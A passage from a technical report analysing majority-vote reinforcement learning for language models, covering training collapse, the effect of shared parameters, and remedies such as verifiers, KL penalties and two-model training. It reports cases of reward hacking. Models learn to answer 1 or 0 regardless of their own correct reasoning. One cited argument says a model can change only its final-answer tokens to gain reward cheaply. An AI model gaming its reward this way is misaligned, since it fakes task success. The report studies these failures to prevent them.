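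Under the conformist curve, an answer just below 50% loses share slowly at first and then quickly. If that answer is correct, outside information could reverse the decline while it is still a sizeable minority. Once it becomes rare, the model produces few correct samples to reward.

The two papers also used very different training conditions, which may explain part of their disagreement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* estimates that, for Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared direction starts to dominate at around 37 to 50 questions per step. Its runs used 256 questions per step and lasted only about 20 steps. Lin and colleagues used batches of 8 problems and went through MATH-500 30 times, so errors had less chance to cancel within a step and more chance to build up. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, errors already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would over nine steps of the majority-reward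 run, and the paper predicts problems when a model keeps returning to the same questions. Zuo and colleagues returned to the same questions and still beat the starting model's vote, but they made only 10 passes over MATH-500.

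## Many questions trained in one model

Training on other questions can correct a wrong majority or undo a right one. In long runs, it can also make a model give the same answer to unrelated questions, which the equation for a single question does not allow. Suppose the number 1 starts as the most common answer to a few dozen problems out of several thousand. Under the conformist curve, 1 would become the only answer to those few dozen and disappear from the rest, but in practice an answer like this can take over all of the problems.

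### One answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, with 32 responses to each. Their largest training set, DAPO, has 17,398 math problems, mostly from a website for competition training. They measured accuracy on three contests outside the training set: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, accuracy rose about as quickly as it did in training with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time as the collapse, the majority reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the starting model. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1.

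Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because its responses always agree. But a model that always answers 204 to one problem and 112 to another earns just as much, so the reward alone cannot explain why training ended with one answer for all problems.

The same thing can happen while the reasoning stays intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of majority-reward training on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The paper classes this as reward hacking, meaning the model raises its reward without doing the task. *Co-rewarding*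 (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained with majority votes on the MATH dataset, so the problem is not limited to DAPO.

### Small and large question sets

He et al. varied the number of questions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. To detect reward hacking, they checked how often the majority reward matched the reward from an answer key. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, and every set of 512 or more showed reward hacking. They ran the three smallest sizes with three random seeds each, and training collapsed in none of the runs with 32 problems and all of the runs with 512.

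Every run had the same number of steps, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the 512-problem set and about once in the largest. This kind of collapse therefore doesn't require many passes over the same questions, and many passes don't always cause it.

Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that a model soon settles on one answer to each problem in a small set, after which all responses earn the same reward and training stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model hasn't settled, and it can reach agreement on all of them by learning to give the same answer to every problem.

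He and colleagues propose that small sets of problems change a model only locally. Their evidence is that the model's output distribution moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. Both explanations are plausible, but neither predicts how many questions are too many.

Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems where the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers were consistently wrong and agreement with them was growing, as the single-question equation predicts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, so the updates to the shared parameters helped on other questions even while they reinforced the errors on these 32.

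### A shared part in every logit

Ding explains the effect of set size with a theory of N questions that all have the same two possible answers, such as yes and no. The logit of question i, which is also the log-odds of yes, has two parts:

z(i) = u(i) + λv

The private part u(i) affects only question i. The shared part v stands for anything that moves all the answers in the same direction, such as a general preference for yes, and λ sets the strength of that effect. At λ = 0.1, an update on question i moves every other question's logit by λ², or 1%, of the change in u(i).

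Each question contributes the three-vote drift derived earlier, F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of yes. With a learning rate of η, the average change in z(i) per step is

(η/N)F(z(i)) + ηλ² × [average of F over all questions]

The private term has a factor of 1/N because each question comes up less often in a larger set. The shared term doesn't have this factor because every question in a batch updates v.

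If half of the questions lean toward yes and the other half lean equally strongly toward no, their effects on v cancel. Chance can upset this balance, for example through a run of yes votes. Suppose the model gives the more likely answer to each question 62% of the time (logits of 0.5 and −0.5), and a common push then adds 0.1 to every logit. The drift is now 0.067 for the questions that lean toward yes and −0.047 for the others. The average is +0.010, so the push grows.

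If the questions start at 88%, with logits of 2 and −2, the same push shrinks instead, because the drifts are 0.076 and −0.084, which average −0.004.

In general, a common push grows if F increases with z, and for three votes this requires

|z| < ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.32

This window covers probabilities between 21% and 79%, the two frequencies at which the conformist cubic is farthest from the diagonal. Below 79%, a leading answer's drift gets stronger as its lead grows, so the questions that the push has helped outweigh those it has hurt. Above 79%, the drift weakens as the answer approaches fixation, so the questions whose lead has shrunk drift back more strongly.

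### The critical number of questions

The private drift takes every question out of the window eventually, so the common push has a limited time to grow. Ding compares the two rates. If all questions start with a logit of size a, then a grows at the rate (η/N)F(a), while a small push w grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the second rate by the first and adding up the growth until the questions leave the window gives

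log of total growth = λ²N × ln[F*/F(a)]

where F* is the drift at the edge of the window, about 0.096. The growth increases with N because questions in a larger set take longer to decide.

Collapse occurs if the push becomes large enough to reverse the questions that lean the other way. If random votes create an initial push of size δ, the critical number of questions is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

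A stronger shared part lowers this number. Questions that the model answers more confidently raise it, because F(a) is then closer to F*, which leaves less of the window to cross. The noise δ matters much less because it enters only through its logarithm.

In Ding's main numerical case, λ is 0.1 and a is 0.5, so F(a) is 0.058 and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514. The growth formula implies that a push roughly doubles with 128 questions and grows 14-fold with 512. Across simulations with different settings, the chance of collapse reached 50% when the logarithm of the growth was about 2.64. Using this value in place of ln(1/δ) gives a critical number of about 514 questions, close to the 536 that Ding estimated directly from simulations of this case.

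Those numbers resemble the threshold between 128 and 512 that He and colleagues found. But Ding chose λ = 0.1 rather than measuring it in a language model, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The theory explains why the largest set could collapse after about one pass. The common push grows at the same rate per step regardless of the number of questions, so it can grow without repeated visits to each one.

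### What the simulations show

Ding simulated training with random votes and random batches, starting with correct majorities on 80% of the questions. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the questions ended up favouring the same answer. In the main case, collapsed runs reached an average reward of 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same score a model would get by answering yes to everything. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings ended differently, depending on sampling noise in about the first 100 passes.

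| Setting | Lower value | Critical number | Higher value | Critical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the shared part, λ | 0.035 | 5,750 | 0.28 | 60 |
| Starting probability of the preferred answer | 54% | 189 | 75% | 8,740 |
| Questions per batch, same learning rate | 8 | 355 | 128 | 765 |
| Votes per question, with GRPO | 3 | 548 | 16 | 1,557 |

The last row shows that more votes let a model train on more questions before it collapses, because they narrow the window in which a common push grows. This adds to the earlier account of vote size, which found that more votes cannot save a minority answer when there is only one question.

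Questions that started at 80% or more for their preferred answer never changed sides, even in runs ten times as long. But a set made up mostly of such questions can still collapse if the rest start closer to 50%. When 30% of the questions started at 57% and the rest at 88%, the simulations collapsed at about 14,700 questions.

An earlier experiment supports this role of confidence. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, by either the model's accuracy or the size of its majority. The model trained on this subset for three passes without collapsing, although it had more than ten times as many problems as the 512 that were too many for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The majority reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.9, so most responses to a typical problem already agreed. They caution that longer training could still lead to collapse.

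He and colleagues likewise found that less certain models collapsed sooner. On the full DAPO set, almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's majority rewards matched the answer key by step 200, compared with more than 80% for a version first trained on worked reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version with additional supervised training lasted longer. Both base models started with more varied output than the versions with additional training. But that training changed more than the models' certainty, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the simulations.

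The theory also suggests why labels from a fixed model prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues let the starting model vote once on every problem, then used the winning answers as labels throughout training. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to what updated votes gave. With a fixed label, a question's drift toward its label is p(1 − p), which gets weaker as the answer becomes more certain. If every question leans toward its own label, a common push therefore shrinks at any level of confidence. This calculation, which is new here, shows that collapse requires both shared parameters and votes that change with the model.

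### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network learned from correct labels until it was between 82% and 92% accurate, and then trained on unlabelled questions with three votes each. The experiment included 924 runs across different networks, sampling temperatures and set sizes.

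The strongest evidence comes from a version of the network without a shared preference. It processes each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts one score from the other, so any general preference for yes cancels out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added an adjustable bias that moves all the answers together. When the bias was at least as strong as an update's effect on its own question, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

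The ordinary version became more likely to collapse as the number of questions grew. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the answers less certain, also led to more collapses. For the more accurate of the two ordinary networks, tripling the temperature raised the number of collapses from 17 to 38 out of 42 runs.

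Forecasts for individual networks were much less successful. Before training, Ding measured how strongly the questions influenced one another and used these values to simulate each run. For each condition and set size, the forecast counted as right if the forecast and the observed share of collapses were both above or both below 50%. It was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.

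The forecasts ranked the runs fairly well. A run that collapsed had a higher predicted risk than one that did not about 87% of the time. But the predicted risks were too low. They averaged 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. For one ordinary network, the theory predicted almost no growth of a common push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

Part of the reason is that the influence between questions changes during training. This influence can protect against collapse, because becoming more certain about one question can make a network more certain of its existing answers to others. The theory predicts that a network with enough of this protection won't collapse, however many questions it is trained on. In one network without a built-in shared preference, the protective influence fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass, measured relative to the part of an update that affects only the question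 being trained. The influence changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this cannot explain why they collapsed more often than predicted.

Questions can share more than a general preference for yes. Ding added a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common across questions. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned a different rule, unrelated to the sums, that split the inputs evenly between yes and no.

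Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Simulations with three, four and six possible answers gave similar thresholds, but each answer was the favourite on an equal share of the questions. The answers to 17,000 competition problems are far more varied. The theory therefore explains well how a common answer can take over, but not yet how a number like 1 gets far enough ahead of so many others.

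### Sets of up to 64 questions

Hwang and colleagues measured how questions influence each other in pretrained models. They trained on 448 sets of 2 to 64 multiple-choice questions, and all the questions in a set updated the same LoRA adapters. Each question had the same ten letters as options, so an update that made the letter C less likely on one question could also make it less likely on another.

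In sets of 64, the answer that was most common at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. A simulation that included the influence between questions had predicted 67%. Sharing therefore changed the outcome on many questions even in sets well within the range that He and colleagues found to be stable, so the questions in a set that avoids collapse can still be far from independent.

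The influence between questions works like the spillover within a single question, except that updates on one question also shift the gap between another's two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues found that a question that settles early on an answer keeps pushing the others toward that answer. Because that answer depends partly on chance, luck on one question can affect the result on another.

Including this influence made the forecasts for individual questions much better. In two groups of shared sets, the simulation had Brier scores of 0.083 and 0.086, while a simulation that treated every question separately would have scored about 0.17 and 0.19. The predicted changes in how often each letter won correlated at 0.97 with the actual changes.

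These forecasts did better than Ding's, although both used measurements from before training. The adapters stayed close to their initial behaviour until the contests were settled, whereas Ding trained the small Transformer for 100 passes and its internal couplings sometimes changed a great deal. The early winner of a question may be easier to forecast than the final state of a long run. Hwang and colleagues also predicted which answer would win, not whether the whole model would collapse.

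### Migration between conformist groups

Cultural evolution theory also models linked populations, as groups that exchange migrants. Henrich and Boyd give the example of two neighbouring cultures with different ideas about the proper bride price. In each culture, 95% of people learn the local custom and 5% learn the other culture's. Under plain copying, this exchange steadily erases the difference. Henrich and Boyd put the loss at 5% per generation, but it is 10% because both cultures move toward each other.

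Conformity works against this loss because newcomers' customs are in the minority. The following calculation, which is new here, uses full conformity with three role models. Suppose one group has a variant at a frequency of one half plus δ and the other has it at one half minus δ. If a share m of each group then comes from the other, the next difference from one half is

δ′ = (1 − 2m)(1.5δ − 2δ³)

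With 5% migration, the groups can settle at 94% and 6%. But this balance is stable only if the groups also return to it after a push that raises the variant in both at once. Migration leaves such a push unchanged, while conformity multiplies it by the slope of the curve, 1.5 − 6δ². The slope exceeds 1 at frequencies between 21% and 79%, the same range that Ding found for questions.

Migration above 12.5% keeps both groups inside this window. Any small lead shared by both groups then grows until they have the same variant. For a weaker conformity coefficient D, the migration threshold is D/(6 + 2D), or only 1.6% at D = 0.1.

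Simulations in *Bridging theory and data* show the same dependence on the strength of conformity. A conformity exponent of 1.4 was enough to keep groups different when there was no migration, but an exponent of 2 was needed to counteract migration. However, the models in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* need "surprisingly little" conformity to maintain realistic differences between groups if migrants conform to the local majority after they arrive.

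In 2020, Denton and colleagues analysed groups linked by migration and concluded that the common claim that conformity can maintain differences between them is "not always true". In 2022, Denton and colleagues reported that introducing or strengthening conformity can even reduce the differences. For example, if there is no migration and one group has a variant at 60% while another has it at 90%, plain copying preserves the 30-point gap, but conformity takes both groups to 100%. Conformity preserves a difference in this case only if the groups have different majorities.

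Shared parameters, like migration, can replace a local majority with one from elsewhere, though firmly settled populations resist both. Migration makes a common push dangerous by keeping groups undecided, whereas shared parameters allow each question to settle on an answer but make the common push grow faster than it would from that question's own votes.

Migration also keeps spreading a group's variant after everyone in the group has adopted it, because people who leave still carry it. Under GRPO, a question stops influencing the others once all its responses agree, because it produces no further updates. This is why a small set of questions can settle on many different answers and stay there, as in the AIME 2024 run. Without conformity, migration would still make groups more alike, but shared parameters would have no effect because there would be no updates to share.

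Adding questions also has a different effect from adding populations. A third or fourth population need not change the proportion of migrants that each one receives. Adding questions slows the private learning on every question but leaves the common push as fast as before, so it acts like a rise in the migration rate. Training on one question can also strengthen different answers to other questions, including correct ones, whereas migration can only mix what the groups already have.

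A model's general preference for one answer may be more like a cognitive bias that people in every group share, which favours the same variant whatever the local majority. According to *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, recent theory indicates that such biases can greatly reduce conformity's ability to maintain local traditions. However, people would have this bias before they start learning, while a model can acquire its preference during training from a run of votes that happen to favour one answer.

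## Penalties, checks and outside votes that change the outcome

The dividing point is at 50% because the reward depends only on the model's own votes. Developers can add a correctness check, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a bonus for variety, or votes from a second model. Each addition adds a term to the equation for p, and solving it again shows whether a correct answer that starts in the minority can survive or win. The equilibria below for checks, penalties and bonuses under a majority vote are original to this report, while the theorem about two models comes from *Co-RL*. The calculations assume two possible answers, with A correct, and use raw rewards except where GRPO is specified.

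### A correctness check

Suppose a response earns the usual majority reward plus an extra w if its answer is correct. With three votes, the gap in expected reward becomes

r(A) − r(B) = 2p − 1 + w

This is zero at p = (1 − w)/2, the new dividing point. A check with w = 0.5 moves the dividing point from 50% to 25%. At w = 1 it is zero, so the correct answer takes over from any starting frequency above zero. With a step size of 1, one replicator update lowers the frequency of a correct answer at 30% by 8.4 percentage points without the check and raises it by 2.1 points when w is 0.5.

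A weak check has less effect when more responses vote. For any odd k, the gap is 2V_(k−2)(p) − 1 + w, so the dividing point is the frequency p at which V_(k−2)(p) = (1 − w)/2.

| Votes | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5% | 25% | 5% | none |
| 15 | 46% | 41% | 29% | none |
| 64 | 48% | 46% | 40% | none |

With 64 votes, a wrong answer B that is sampled 60% of the time wins about 95% of votes held, so responses giving B receive nearly the full majority reward on average. A bonus much smaller than 1 can't offset this, but a bonus of 1 is enough for any number of votes because the majority reward never favours B by more than 1.

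Real checks make mistakes, which lowers their effective weight from w to wJ. J is the share of correct answers a check accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis of faulty checkers. A check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.6, so w must be about 1.7 to remove the dividing point.

Cultural traits behave the same way when people follow the majority but also prefer one variant for its own sake. Suppose half of all learners adopt the majority variant among three role models. The other half copy one person at random but accept the less attractive variant only 20% of the time. The preferred variant spreads if it starts above 10%. A useful innovation at 5% still dies out unless migrants or people who learn for themselves bring it past 10%. Payoff bias, or copying people who do well, has a similar effect if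 the better variant reliably makes people do better. Tooby's objection to conformity therefore weakens as content or payoff bias gets stronger, and no longer applies once the bias outweighs the pull of the majority.

### Checking only the winner

Checking every answer takes a lot of computation, so JURY-RL, a method by Chen and colleagues, checks only the most common one. Each of the model's eight responses to a mathematics problem counts as a vote for its answer. One language model then translates the problem and the winning answer into a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. A second model compares the translation with the original, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. If it succeeds, responses with the winning answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

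The rewards given after a failed check matter just as much. If every response then earned 0, a correct answer would gain from winning a split vote and lose nothing from losing one. The dividing point would disappear, but a rare correct answer's first win would take a long time. At a frequency of 10%, a correct answer wins 2.8% of three-response votes and 0.3% of eight-response votes.

Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback reward called ResZero, which slightly penalises the unverified winner and rewards the remaining answers according to how common they are. When there are only two answers and the check is perfect, this works as well as an answer key, because every response with the wrong winner earns a little less than every response with the correct answer. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which turns this small difference into a full-sized advantage.

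When the responses contain three or more different answers, ResZero can favor the second most common one. Suppose four of the eight responses give an unverified answer, three give another and one gives a third. At the published setting, the rewards are −0.0025, +0.086 and −0.2475, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. The most common answer is almost unaffected, while the least common gets a heavy penalty even if it is correct. JURY-RL therefore helps a correct answer much more when it is in second place than when it is in third.

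The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and general tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reward | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Check, then zero if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Check, then majority reward if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

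JURY-RL beats the majority reward by 0.9 to 2.8 points and roughly matches the answer key, but the third row casts doubt on how much of that gain comes from the check. The method in that row gives the majority reward whether the check succeeds or fails, so it should score the same as the majority reward in the first row. Yet the two rows differ by 7.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute the third row's low scores to rewarding the majority after verification fails, but plain majority voting does that too. Unless the code differs from the published formula, chance differences between runs can be larger than JURY-RL's advantage. The scores also do not show which questions ended up on the other side of the dividing point, so they cannot confirm that it moved.

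Verification initially adds about 200 seconds per step to training Qwen2.5-7B, which takes about 100 seconds per step with an answer key. The added time falls later because the system stores results and reuses them when an answer recurs. Accepted answers were correct 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% when a language model acted as judge. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but a valid proof doesn't show that an answer is correct if the theorem misstates the problem.

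Coverage is also worse on harder problems, where a check would be most useful. The translation step produced usable Lean statements for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. ResZero penalises a correct winning answer when verification fails. Hwang and colleagues suggest saving effort by using forecasts made before training to find questions whose outcome is still open, and labelling those. That would make good use of a weak check, since a small w matters most near the dividing point. It would not help with questions where a wrong answer already has a large lead.

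### A penalty for leaving the starting model

GRPO's optional KL penalty pulls the model back toward a fixed reference model. Let p_ref be the reference model's probability of A and b the weight of the penalty. With three votes, the average change in A's log-odds is

p(1 − p) × [(2p − 1) − b(logit p − logit p_ref)]

where logit p is the log-odds of A. Setting the bracket to zero gives the mixed equilibria:

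logit p = logit p_ref + (2p − 1)/b

If p_ref is one half, then p = 1/2 is always a solution. Near that point, the vote's push away from it grows by 2 per unit of p, and the penalty's pull back grows by 4b. The even split is therefore stable only if b exceeds 1/2. Below that value, the model settles at one of two uneven mixtures, about 85% to 15% at b = 0.4 and about 98% to 2% at b = 0.25.

The reference model is usually the starting model, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. With two answers, the one that starts above 50% still rises and the other still falls, but the penalty changes where they stop.

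| Penalty weight b | An answer at 60% settles at | An answer at 40% settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 13% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% |

A strong penalty keeps a correct minority answer common enough for a later check to find, but it holds back correct majorities by the same amount. At b = 1, a correct answer that would rise from 60% to 100% without the penalty stops at 68%. Calculating the penalty also requires running the reference model on every response.

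Near a tie, using more votes strengthens the bias toward the majority answer, so an even split needs a stronger penalty to be stable. The penalty strength b must exceed half the slope of V_(k−2) at one half.

| Votes | Smallest b that keeps an even split stable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 1.47 |
| 32 | 2.17 |
| 64 | 3.13 |

GRPO raises these thresholds further, to about 0.71 for three votes and 6.3 for 64.

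Developers use much weaker penalties. Chen and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.005, and *Evolving Language Models without Labels* uses 0.001 with 64 votes, following TTRL's settings. At b = 0.005, the raw-reward equation gives the losing answer an equilibrium share of around 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small to detect by sampling. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the threshold.

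The correspondence between b and a practical coefficient is also uncertain when responses contain reasoning. GRPO adds up the penalty token by token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a model can therefore earn the majority reward with little penalty by changing only the tokens of its final answer. This fits the earlier case of a model that worked out 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. However, the argument is based only on the number of tokens changed, and the size of the penalty on each token also matters. An answer that contradicts the reasoning before it can be extremely improbable under the reference model, and one such token can add more to the penalty than many small changes in the reasoning.

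Rad and colleagues analyse the same kind of penalty with a checker whose error rates stay fixed. They find exactly one equilibrium for any positive penalty, and the model reaches it from every mixed starting point. With a fixed checker, the term 2p − 1 becomes a constant J, so the equation has only one solution. A majority vote can produce two stable equilibria because its accuracy depends on p.

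### When the reference moves

All of this requires a fixed reference. A penalty toward the previous policy only delays fixation, as the theorem in *PowerFlow* showed.

Updating the reference occasionally has a similar result. Suppose b is 1, an answer starts at 60%, and a developer replaces the reference with the current model each time training settles. The answer rises to 68%, then 80%, then 90%, and keeps rising with each replacement. A developer who wants the penalty to protect minority answers has to keep the reference fixed.

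A fixed reference can also reverse a change caused by updates on other questions. Suppose A starts at 60% with three votes, and such updates push it far below 50%. If b is above about 0.34, the equation has no stable equilibrium where B leads, so A recovers once those updates stop. With a smaller b, B can keep its new lead.

Culture has an equivalent in biased reconstruction. People rarely copy a behaviour perfectly, and their errors may favour a version that is easier to remember or more intuitive. Suppose a share u of those who would have adopted a local custom reconstruct it as a more intuitive alternative. If q is the frequency of the custom, then

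q′ = (1 − u)[q + Dq(1 − q)(2q − 1)]

The custom can persist only if u is no greater than D/(8 + D). With three role models and full conformity (D = 1), this limit is 11%. If u is 5%, a custom that starts above 56% levels off at 94%. When D is 0.1, the limit falls to 1.2%, so even a slight bias in reconstruction erases the custom everywhere. This agrees with the theory about shared cognitive biases in the last section.

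Biased reconstruction always pulls towards the intuitive version, whereas a KL penalty pulls towards whatever mixture of answers the reference model started with. If that model mostly gave a wrong answer, the penalty helps to preserve that answer.

### Bonuses for variety

A bonus for rare answers would act as anticonformity. Suppose each response earns an extra u times the share of responses that give a different answer. With three votes, the gap in expected reward becomes

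r(A) − r(B) = (1 − u)(2p − 1)

A small bonus weakens conformity, and a bonus above 1 reverses it, which makes the even split stable.

With more votes, the same bonus can produce a stable mixture away from 50%. At 64 votes and u = 2, the vote is stronger near a tie, the bonus is stronger near fixation, and they balance when the leading answer has 75%. This resembles the behavior of the fruit flies, which conformed to a 60% majority but not to an 83% majority. The bonus would keep a correct minority answer at 25%, but it would also stop a correct leading answer from rising above 75%.

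EVOL-RL, the method in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, rewards variety in the reasoning rather than in the final answer. It takes a majority vote among 64 responses. A separate model then converts the reasoning in each response into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two lines of reasoning are. A response with the winning answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and one with any other answer earns between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more unusual reasoning earns more. The novelty bonus therefore changes which reasoning gets the most credit, but it never gives a losing answer a higher reward than the winning one.

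EVOL-RL also has an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many next tokens. For two single-token answers, the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward an even split. With three votes, its weight would need to exceed 0.5 to keep that split stable, but EVOL-RL uses 0.003. A third change loosens the cap on how much one update can raise the probability of a rare but highly rewarded response.

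According to the equation for a single question, none of this should prevent fixation. The equation fits TTRL well. Before Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a single response was correct 10.0% of the time, and the chance of at least one correct response in 16 was 32.4%. After training, both figures were 16.7%, which is possible only if the model always solved five of the problems and never solved the other 25. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base ended at 20.0% on both measures, or six problems out of 30.

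With EVOL-RL, the smaller model scored 20.6% from one response and 40.9% from 16, which means many problems still had both right and wrong answers. On the unseen AIME 2025 problems, it scored 17.1% and 42.0%, compared with 4.6% and 18.5% under TTRL.

The equation probably fails here because it leaves out the reasoning. Unlike a plain majority reward, EVOL-RL still rewards some responses more than others when they all agree on the answer. The reasoning therefore keeps changing after the answers converge, and new reasoning can lead to new answers. In this way the bonus can preserve alternatives indirectly, even though it never rewards disagreement as anticonformity would.

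The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, only partly support this explanation. After training on AIME 2024, the version without the novelty reward still scored 35.6% with 16 responses, well above TTRL's 16.7%, so the entropy bonus and the looser cap must account for much of that difference. The novelty reward mattered more after training on MATH-500. Removing it lowered the 16-response score on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it only to 38.5%.

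A more direct measurement is how often at least one response is right when the majority is wrong. Over 180 steps on MATH-500, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% under TTRL and stayed at about 50% under EVOL-RL. The set of questions with a wrong majority changes during training, so these figures do not track the same questions. They suggest that EVOL-RL keeps correct minority answers available, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee those answers will win the vote.

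Computing novelty adds around 100 seconds per step, a small part of the total. Longer responses also require more computation. Between steps 40 and 105, average response length rose from 593 to 1,983 tokens under EVOL-RL and fell from 524 to 488 under TTRL. Some of EVOL-RL's higher accuracy may come simply from giving the model more room to reason.

### Votes from a second model

Co-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains two models at once and uses each one's majority answer as the label for the other. In cultural terms, these are two populations whose learners take all their role models from the other population. If the models give the correct answer to a question with probabilities p_A and p_B, then with an odd number of votes k

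change in p_A = q(p_A) × [2V_k(p_B) − 1]

change in p_B = q(p_B) × [2V_k(p_A) − 1]

The factor q is always positive, so it changes only the speed. Each model therefore moves toward the correct answer when the other is above 50% and away from it when the other is below.

Yang and colleagues prove that if p_A + p_B, the sum of the two models' probabilities of answering correctly, starts above 1, both models end up correct, and if it starts below 1, both end up wrong. Consider a question with starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The first model's probability falls at first because the second model's votes are mostly wrong, while the second model's probability rises. Whichever model starts closer to 0.5 crosses it first, which puts both models on the same side. Here the second model crosses first because it starts 0.3 away and the first starts 0.4 away. Both probabilities then rise to 1.

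The proof uses a measure of how far a model is from 50%, on either side. The difference between the two models' values on this measure never changes, so the model that starts closer to 50% must reach it first.

In one illustration, two models answer the same questions. On half of them, the first model starts at 90% accuracy and the second at 20%, and these figures are swapped on the other half, so each model averages 55%. If they trained separately, each would end at 50%, but together they reach 100%.

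With the same boundary, joint training can also spread errors. If the models start at 0.6 and 0.3, the first would reach the correct answer on its own, but the sum is only 0.9, so joint training makes both of them wrong. If starting probabilities were spread evenly over all combinations, separate and joint training would both average 50% accuracy. Co-RL raises the average only if, when the two models disagree, the correct one tends to be more confident.

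The theorem also depends on small steps and equal learning rates. If each model fully copies the other's voting results at every update, the two keep swapping answers and never agree. With three votes, for example, starting values of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.10 and 0.97, then 1.00 and 0.03. If one model learns more slowly, it takes longer to reach 50%, so its answer is more likely to win.

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of language models on the MATH dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The full method, Co-RL+, pairs models from different families and gives one of them rephrased questions.

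| Model | Before training | TTRL | Co-RL+ | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ beats TTRL by 0.8 to 3.4 points. On visual mathematics, Co-RL without rephrasing beats TTRL in six of eight settings. Co-RL+ also beats training with the answer key on all four language models, so better labels cannot fully explain its gains.

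The models' errors support the idea behind the theorem. Before training, exactly one model in a pair was correct on 29% to 33% of problems for models from different families, and on 19% to 25% for models from the same family or two runs of the same model. Across 12 training runs, pairs that agreed less gained more over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88. However, these figures do not show whether the correct model was the more confident one, which the theorem requires.

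Pairs from the same model family, including two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also did better than TTRL on average, which suggests a benefit that the boundary does not explain. Two copies of the same model start with equal probabilities, so p_A + p_B exceeds 1 exactly when each model is above 50%. The theorem therefore predicts no advantage for them over separate training.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Co-RL finished about 22 points above TTRL on MATH-500. Stability may account for some of this gap, since TTRL's accuracy collapsed late in training. In Ding's theory, a shared preference drives collapse. A second model with separate parameters often won't have that preference, so its votes can counteract it, but the preference can still grow if both models develop it.

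Because training a second model doubles the parameters and computation, Yang and colleagues also compared Co-RL with two models that trained separately under TTRL and pooled their answers at test time. With eight responses per question in each case, the Co-RL pair scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Co-RL also helped when one partner was weaker. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.4 to 57.4 when it trained alongside Qwen2.5-3B, whose score rose from 42.1 to 47.8.

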